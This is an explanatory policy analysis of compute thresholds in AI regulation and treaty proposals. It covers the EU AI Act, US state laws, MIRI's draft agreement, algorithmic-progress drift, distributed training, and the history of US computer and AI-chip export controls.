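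A developer that expects to reach the 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, which can mean before training starts. Later work by the same developer adds to the total, so releasing a new version does not restart the count. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

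Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties for the modification if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For DeepSeek-V3, the limit would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission chose a fraction because the same training data takes more compute to process on a larger model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original total, which the Commission's *General FAQ* calls exceptional, the limit is a third of the relevant EU threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning a model it covered.

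The American order set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. This was meant to cover small specialised models like AlphaFold without also requiring reports on hundreds of ordinary language models.

Under California's SB 53, the compute count includes the developer's later fine-tuning, and only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. New York's law has a similar revenue test. Illinois passed a comparable law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

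### Four proposals for a treaty

Proposals for international agreements go further and ban training above a certain size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of them and found that four specified thresholds. The four were Al Ramiah and colleagues' paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025). Two of the proposals also limit the speed of a group of connected chips, in operations per second (FLOP/s).

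| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on chip clusters above | Licence or monitoring of clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
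| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The compute thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of 1,000. The lowest would make it illegal to train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, while the highest would allow a developer to use 300 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 took. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the 10^25 figure only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

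The speed limits determine how quickly someone could break the limit on total compute. Nvidia's H100 AI chip can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so Miotti's maximum of 10^19 FLOP/s is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre's maximum to about 100,000. At full speed, the largest cluster Miotti would allow would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while Aguirre's would take 116 days. Aguirre's speed limit would therefore do much less on its own to enforce the limit on total compute, and inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing.

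### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

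Under the draft, anyone may train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a government must first give the coalition's technical staff the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Above 10^24, training is illegal unless the technical staff grant an exception for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars. Either the United States or China can veto an exception.

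The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it effectively uses a numerical limit to determine purpose.

The limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, which is any training after the initial run, and is mainly meant for existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The coalition could not stop people from running those copies, but it could try to stop them from making large improvements. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the limit is about 33 times lower than the threshold set by the EU's one-third rule. Exceeding the limit is illegal, while exceeding the EU threshold requires filing documents.

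The draft applies these limits to each training run, and the articles that define them contain no rule for adding up successive runs on one model. A developer could argue that twenty runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP were all exempt from monitoring, although their combined compute would exceed the threshold for the post-training ban. The EU avoids this problem by counting compute cumulatively, and a treaty would need a similar rule.

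Finally, any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site open to inspectors. Chips in different buildings would count as one cluster if they are networked to work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. An H100's peak 8-bit speed is about 1,979 trillion operations per second, so at half that speed:

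16 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The claim is correct on those assumptions. With 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the run would take twice as long. The same cluster would need two years to reach the main ban's threshold of 10^24, which the draft's notes call "somewhat impractical". But someone with this legal, uninspected cluster could break the post-training ban, set at 10^23, in 73 days, so 16 chips looks too generous if the post-training limit is important.

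### Why the ban is below existing models

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, and use compute only as a proxy for capability. They think nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high is far worse than setting it too low. In the earlier invented example, this means counting a missed model as a catastrophe, which makes a low limit best even for a ban.

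A margin also allows for better training methods, which let developers get more from the same compute each year. If someone trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

The draft would let people keep using existing models, though use on larger clusters would be monitored. DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would remain legal, even though training a new model with that much compute would not. The draft is milder in this respect than some arms treaties, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

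One objection is that the threshold would cover too many models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counted more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, up from two in 2017. It argued that a threshold well below the most advanced models would burden developers and regulators without good reason, because smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks. The paper was discussing thresholds that trigger scrutiny, and the objection is stronger against a ban. Scher and colleagues would answer that they want to act before a model poses an extreme risk.

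A low threshold is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably spot data centres with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s or more, because they draw around 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. These estimates are for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

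On the draft's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, a hidden site would need the following times to break each proposed ban.

| H100 chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |

A site too small for satellites to find could break the 10^24 ban in a couple of days but would need more than three years to break one at 10^27. A higher ban is therefore much easier to verify, but would also permit much more capable models. Neither group of researchers can avoid this tradeoff by choosing a better number.

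Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could also find chips through mandatory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians and rewards for whistleblowers, but they admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16. Their figure of 10,000 chips for satellite detection rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

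The problem of hidden chips is worst when an agreement begins. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their essential components, so Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track nearly every new chip from the factory. If they did, few new chips could join the hidden stock, and it would shrink as the old ones wore out, typically within a few years.

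## Why a compute threshold drifts away from what it was meant to catch

Even if inspectors could find every chip, a fixed compute threshold would gradually miss more of the models it was meant to catch. Drafters choose a limit such as 10^24 FLOP based on what a model trained with that much compute can do at the time. Developers then learn to train better models with the same amount of compute, so the models under the limit become more capable.

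### Better training methods

A better model design, training procedure or set of training data lets a developer reach the same test scores with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer can stay within a fixed limit T and build a model that would have required T × g^t at the start.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of g that run from 3 to 60. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, two years of progress at those rates give:

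10^24 × 3^2 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

10^24 × 60^2 = 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP

At the low rate, developers could legally build models that once took almost as much compute as the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and at the high rate, models that once took more than even the most permissive treaty proposals would allow.

| Yearly factor | What a 10^24 limit permits after one year | After two years | Limit needed to keep the original meaning after two years |
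|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^22 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| 60 | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

Governments could lower the limit to compensate, but at the highest rate the limit would soon be unenforceable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would leave up to 16 H100 chips uninspected, and that many chips could do 2.8 × 10^20 operations in about five hours.

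A regulator could track this drift by recording the least compute any developer has needed to reach each of several fixed test scores. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, compares two of Alibaba's models in this way. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on tests. A tenfold saving in that time is equivalent to a 40-fold saving in a year. The newer model cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers, so some of the computation had moved from training to inference. But the two models were close in ability even before the newer one was trained to reason at length.

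### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The lowest and highest figures measure different things. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of 3 covers only pretraining, the long initial training run, for models from 2012 to 2023. Scher's figure of 60 covers 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from later training.

Scher took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each score, drew a line through the models that had set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The slopes ranged from a twofold to a 30,000-fold reduction in compute per year, with a median of 16-fold and an average, using Scher's own weights, of about 60-fold. Scher's overall estimate is about 20-fold per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

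A spread that wide suggests the method is fragile. Few developers publish their training compute, so each line rests on a handful of models. If the first of them used compute wastefully, later progress can look faster than it was. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, suspected that the results depended on two such models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both, and the median stayed at 16 while the average fell to 44. Shah accepted this but still thought the figures too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. Their forecasts were still fairly close. Scher expected the compute needed for one high score to fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and Shah expected about 13-fold.

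Estimates vary by method even within one paper. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the main approach gives a factor of 6, a different statistical fit gives 20, and direct comparison of models gives about 10, with individual results ranging from 2 to 400.

Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly developers become able to repeat an existing result with less compute. Other researchers want to know how fast the best models would improve if compute stayed constant. That rate may be lower, since the developers of the best models have nobody to copy. Catch-up is usually the more relevant rate for a treaty limit chosen with existing models in mind.

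Some past progress may also have depended on growth in compute itself. Earlier research had found that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured the effect of removing key innovations from small models, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations from the literature added less than another tenfold. Much of the rest seems to appear only in larger training runs. In their tests, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

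If that pattern holds, the formula overstates how fast a treaty limit would drift, because a ban on larger runs would also stop the gains that come only with size. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) puts progress at only about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. But the experiments in the earlier paper went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so its conclusions about large models are extrapolated to runs using 100,000 times more compute. Better data may also explain much of the past gain, and a compute limit would not stop developers from improving their data.

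The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50, though he admits that his guess might change from day to day. Ho's range implies that after two years, a model trained within a 10^24 FLOP limit could match one that once needed between 4 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. These estimates are too uncertain for drafters to responsibly fix a schedule of reductions in advance.

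### Small models that learn from large ones

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, can save a developer most of the training compute. According to an article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team, an early student model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability while using 3% of the compute. Developers now distil models routinely. Meta, for instance, trained its smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one.

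Developers can also fine-tune a finished model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The EU's one-third rule for modified models would therefore miss nearly all fine-tuning, however much danger it added.

Distillation mostly passes on abilities that the teacher model already has, so it is a bigger problem for a rule meant to stop dangerous abilities from spreading than for one meant to stop them from appearing. A treaty that leaves existing models in use also leaves them available as teachers, so its compute threshold would start to drift from its purpose on the day the treaty took effect.

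A regulator might suspect distillation if a small model scored nearly as well as a much larger one and far better than others trained with similar compute. The regulator could not tell from scores alone whether the developer had trained it on another model's outputs or found a better method, and would need records of where the training data came from.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

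When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, so total training compute was a fair guide to ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed, has since become a much larger part of training. Compute used for reinforcement learning can improve a model far more than the same amount used for extra pretraining.

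Epoch AI illustrates this with two OpenAI models from 2024. The company probably built o1 by giving GPT-4o reasoning training, using perhaps less than a tenth of the original pretraining compute. With that training and more time to reason, the score on hard science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and on difficult mathematics problems from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. A regulator who added the two stages together would have counted at most a tenth more compute.

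The returns to reinforcement learning are uneven, however. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, around 10^26 FLOP. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the result did not seem much better.

Reinforcement learning works especially well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so developers can strengthen some skills more than others. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on an overall index of ability and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On software engineering, Fable scored higher, with 167 to Astra's 164. Ranking the two models by total FLOP gives only one order, so it could not have predicted both results.

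Regulators could look for this kind of drift if developers' accounts listed pretraining and later training separately. A rising share for later training would suggest that the total no longer meant what it once did. Epoch AI argues that governments could have kept up by updating the threshold from time to time if pretraining had only become more efficient. But developers now improve models with several kinds of computing, whose effects nobody can yet compare reliably, so a new number would probably not be enough.

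### More computation for each answer

After training, a user can still improve a model's answers by giving it more computation for each problem, for example by letting it reason for longer. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference can match the effect of three to ten times as much pretraining. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. That thousandfold difference in training is within the research's range, since four tenfold increases in inference would match 81 to 10,000 times as much pretraining.

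Extra inference often stops helping after a few such increases, though developers are finding ways to delay that point. It is also too expensive for a company to provide to every customer. But the expense offers little protection against someone who needs good answers to only a few questions, such as how to make a biological weapon. A regulator can check for the problem by having testers repeat an evaluation with larger and larger inference budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not found the limit of what the model can do.

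*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) found that no existing regime based on compute thresholds attached an obligation to inference. It surveyed only the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's non-statutory code of practice. Ord points out that the EU's code of practice calls for developers to account for inference when they assess a model. The two findings are compatible because the EU code applies to models already over the threshold, and heavy use of inference does not bring a smaller model under the rules.

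*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's paper, explains that if inference were added to the count, whether a model exceeded the threshold would depend on how someone used it as well as on the model itself. The same downloaded file could be below the limit on one person's computer and above it on another's. Tools such as web search and programming software create a similar problem, because they make a model more capable without additional training.

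### Training spread over many sites

Distributed training can hide a training run, though it does not reduce the compute a model needs. Computers in several places each do part of the work and exchange results over a network. If the exchange took no time, 100 clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. Communication does slow the work, but developers keep reducing the delay. The research Barnett cites includes a 2026 project to pretrain a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet.

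The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would legally treat such a network as a single cluster, so the difficulty is discovering that the sites are connected. Internet providers could look for unusual data transfer patterns between them, although Barnett warns that a skilled operator might disguise these. Governments could also limit an uninspected cluster's memory. They could lower the number of chips it is allowed, too, but would then have to inspect many more sites.

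Domestic rules have the same weakness. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* discusses American proposals that would have made data centres check a customer's identity only if the customer used enough compute to train a regulated model. A customer who split the work among several providers might never reach that amount at any of them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That argument is persuasive for a company with employees who might talk, but less so for a state that had decided to break a treaty, because it would be less afraid of its own regulators.

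### Which losses governments could reverse

Drift would matter less if governments could wait until a threshold had clearly failed and then fix it. In August 2026, Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rated how easily governments could undo 15 developments that could leave them unable to restrain AI.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods and inference scaling; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of AI that can operate without people |
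| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; AI companies' influence; states' refusal of inspections; lack of enforcement |

These are one researcher's judgments, and Barnett's institute favours a halt, but the reasoning behind the first row is strong. Governments cannot make people forget a published training method, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted. The largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary disk.

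Training a dangerous model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so once such a model existed, inspectors would have to look for far smaller sites. Barnett adds that no clear warning would mark the point of no return, and recommends acting early. A regime meant to last more than a few months would probably also have to restrict research into better training methods, and compliance with that restriction is harder to verify than a count of chips.

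### Whether compute thresholds are worth keeping

Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in her July 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", partly because they ignored improvements made at inference. That point looked prescient two months later, when OpenAI announced o1. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a Cohere policy paper based on the essay, suggested adjusting thresholds over time, using other measures alongside them and defining more clearly how to count FLOP, rather than dropping thresholds altogether.

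In the autumn of 2024, after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and questioned its use of compute, Transformer accepted that compute was a poor measure of danger but defended it as a cheap first screen. Regulators would test every model above the threshold and restrict only those that proved dangerous. Without a screen, they would have to test every new model, at a cost that large companies could afford but many startups could not. Alternatives such as the number of users are even less closely related to a model's ability, and nobody can measure them until after release.

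The reply works best for light duties such as registration, where, as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out, a mistake leads only to unnecessary paperwork. It gives little support to a treaty that bans training above a compute threshold, because no later test would correct the errors. Supporters of a ban have to argue instead from how much harm a missed model could do.

Even as a screen, a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. Better methods let developers train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, while bigger budgets put a growing number of ordinary models above it. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is that 81 models will exceed even 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator who wants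 to examine only the most advanced models would need to raise the threshold, while one who wants to stop a particular ability from spreading would need to lower it. Transformer's article mentions this choice without settling it, and much of the disagreement about where to set the threshold comes from people having different aims.

The EU's 10^25 threshold is only a presumption, but Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects it to matter more in practice than a presumption normally would, because officials with limited staff need some way to decide where to look. Relying on it works while a few well-known companies build all the leading models. If smaller developers catch up through better methods, officials may not know whom to examine.

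After the veto, California's governor asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), concluded that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that it may work best as an inexpensive initial filter. The experts preferred, in principle, thresholds based on risk tests or on a model's actual effects, but thought neither was ready. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the measure, not just change the number.

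One possible replacement is "effective compute", which *Training Compute Thresholds* describes as highly promising. It multiplies actual FLOP by the gain from better methods, so a run that is ten times as efficient counts ten times as much. That would correct the drift if anyone could measure the gain. Estimates of it range from 3 to 60 times a year, so two honest inspectors could disagree by a factor of 20 about a model built on methods one year newer.

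The most useful evidence for narrowing the dispute would come from testing a random sample of models below the threshold, with generous inference budgets and good tools. If hardly any proved dangerous, compute would be working as a screen, despite its theoretical faults. If many did, the threshold would be saving small firms money by exposing the public to risk. Regulators could also record how much compute was used to train the first model to show each dangerous ability. Supporters of thresholds expect those abilities to appear first in the largest training runs, so a few clear exceptions would seriously weaken their case.

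The argument about startups depends on what a reliable test costs, which may fall as testers automate more of the work. If a developer could test a small model for a few hundred dollars, there would be little reason to exempt it. Researchers could estimate the drift better by repeating the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues on much larger models and including the later stages of training. Those experiments need a great deal of compute, and the companies that have it seldom publish such results.

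## Revising a threshold: computer and chip export limits, and update rules for AI

If governments keep a compute threshold, they will have to change it from time to time. The United States has already done this with another measure of computing. It limited exports of fast computers from the early 1990s, and raised the limit almost a thousandfold in eight years before abandoning the measure.

### The limit on computer exports

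The US government wanted to keep countries such as China and Russia from using American computers for military work. It rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from the machine's design. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that a higher rating meant more raw speed in principle but did not show how well a machine would do a particular job.

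From 1996, the computer export rules sorted countries into four tiers. The threshold mattered most for the third tier, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel, according to GAO testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Until 2000, the government set a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones.

| Date | Exports to third-tier countries needed a licence above |
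|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS (military), 7,000 (civilian) |
| July 1999 | 6,500 (military), 12,300 (civilian) |
| February 2000 | 12,500 (military), 20,000 (civilian) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions from 1993 to January 2002, most of them in the last two years of that period. The limit for military buyers rose fifteenfold in the 23 months after February 2000. If processor speeds were doubling every 18 months, processors became only about two and a half times faster in those 23 months. Manufacturers were also putting more processors into each machine, and the government based the 190,000 figure on a 32-processor server.

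Officials did not always update the lower thresholds that depended on the main one. One anti-terrorism review exempted computers rated at 500 MTOPS or less. In 1998 the general control level rose from 260 to 2,000, so every controlled computer was too fast for the exemption. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export rules, reported in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that officials had repeatedly overlooked this. Another control still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of the Intel 386, a chip from 1985. A treaty with several compute limits could avoid this problem by defining the smaller ones as fractions of the largest, as the EU does with its one-third rule for modified models.

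### Why MTOPS stopped working

Foreign buyers who could link many slow machines into a cluster did not need a single fast one. By early 2001, GAO had reported that this made the controls ineffective, and had called MTOPS an "outdated and invalid" measure. The State Department agreed that countries could get around the limit by clustering. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded instead that a cluster was less capable than a high-performance computer built as one machine.

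Both departments had a point, because a cluster does well on a problem that divides into nearly independent parts, and less well when the processors must constantly exchange results. MTOPS did not reflect this difference. It gave similar ratings to racks of ordinary processors and to vector computers, expensive machines that apply one operation to a long row of numbers at a time and that mattered more for national security. It also counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap chips had become good at, and so overstated the chips' scientific usefulness by as much as a factor of two.

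Officials had been considering replacements for the old formula since 1999. They could have counted processors, or added the speed of memory and connections to the formula, but each option was hard to define or required manufacturers to provide more confidential data. In December 2005, the Wassenaar members agreed on a new measure. It counts only arithmetic on 64-bit numbers and multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The limit of 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second therefore allowed a vector computer about 0.83 trillion actual operations a second and an ordinary cluster 2.5 trillion.

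The bureau called the 0.3 weight a rough approximation. It chose the limit partly to reflect what Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts could already do, so the limit depended on what the government thought it could still control as well as what it thought was dangerous. Governments soon had to raise the new limit too, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) describes one such increase.

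The change of measure also had a drawback that nobody could have been expected to foresee in 2006. The new formula ignored short numbers, including the 16-bit and 8-bit numbers that AI training mostly uses, and it discounted clusters, which are very good at AI training. It was therefore a poor guide to the computers that would matter most for AI.

### Chips designed to sit under a limit

In October 2022 the Commerce Department introduced a separate control on AI chips for China and some other countries. It had already sent notices to Nvidia and AMD, the two main American designers, in late August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The new control again counted operations on short numbers. It multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation.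 Regulators now call the result total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992.

A chip needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition was meant to single out chips suited to large clusters. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections but the same processing speed.

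| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence needed under the October 2022 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No |

The H800's total processing performance (TPP) was more than three times the limit, but the limit didn't apply because the chip's connections were slow enough. Slow connections hamper a large training run, though engineers can partly work around them. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s.

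A year later the department dropped the connection test and required a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop manufacturers from selling a powerful chip as several smaller ones. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal pieces, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 19.4. The new rule also required a licence for any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it would cover all four pieces.

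The 2023 rule also had a lower tier, which covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it missed the first pair of conditions by 32 in TPP and the second by about 0.3 in density. Neither pair covered memory speed, which is especially useful for inference, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, then agreed that summer to let sales resume.

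In January 2026 the bureau moved some much faster chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. According to the Compute Law Blog, a chip qualifies if its TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* says Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X benefit, subject to a 25% tariff, a cap on volume, outside testing and checks on customers. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so the government appears to have set the limits to fit a product already on the market.

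The 2022 and 2026 rules each set two limits but combined them differently. In 2022 a chip was controlled only if it reached both limits, so a designer could avoid control by staying below one. In 2026 a chip gets the more lenient treatment only if it stays below both, so slowing the memory doesn't help if the processor is too fast. This is the safer way to combine two proxies, but it catches more harmless products, and designers can still improve whatever neither proxy measures.

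### Renting chips instead of buying them

By November 2026 Chinese companies could legally use Nvidia chips either by buying ones that complied with the export limits or by renting restricted ones in data centres abroad. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that both were in short supply, and that a rack of restricted B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market.

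Limits on a chip's performance do not prevent remote rental, because the chip never enters China. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stressed in guidance that the licence requirement can depend on where the company using the chips is headquartered. A rule that took effect on 19 November then set a limit on remote use. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent the existing restrictions.

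An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. About 760 H100s provide that much. Running 16-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, they could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 in about 100 days, so a useful amount of computing falls outside the licence requirement.

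The limit also applies to the total across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work as one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty similarly counts chips in different buildings together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), published the day the rule took effect, advises operators with several sites to assess whether the rule would add them together and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and the law firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main issues.

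### Who may change the number

The drafters of an AI agreement could require every party to consent to each change. This protects states from obligations they never accepted, but it is slow. The Novichok amendment took effect 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, it would fall by a factor of 12 to 10,000 in that time, while a fixed AI limit would stay the same.

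A party may also stop waiting for the others and change a limit on its own. In January 2002 the United States raised its computer export limit to 190,000 MTOPS without the consensus of the other Wassenaar members. State Department officials told GAO that acting alone might make it harder to agree on other export controls later.

A faster method is to delegate the decision. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 FLOP threshold without new legislation, though the European Parliament or the member governments can block the change within three months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act contains no formula for updates, and cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. In April 2026 the threshold was still 10^25, and the Commission had not committed to changing it.

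A 1998 American statute went further by requiring the President to report to Congress before raising the computer limit. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the report for the 2002 increase did not adequately address any of these questions. It had criticised earlier increases on similar grounds in reports including *Export Controls* (2001). The increases went ahead anyway. A duty to give reasons is weak if an auditor can only criticise them afterward, so a treaty body that examined proposed changes would need the power to delay them.

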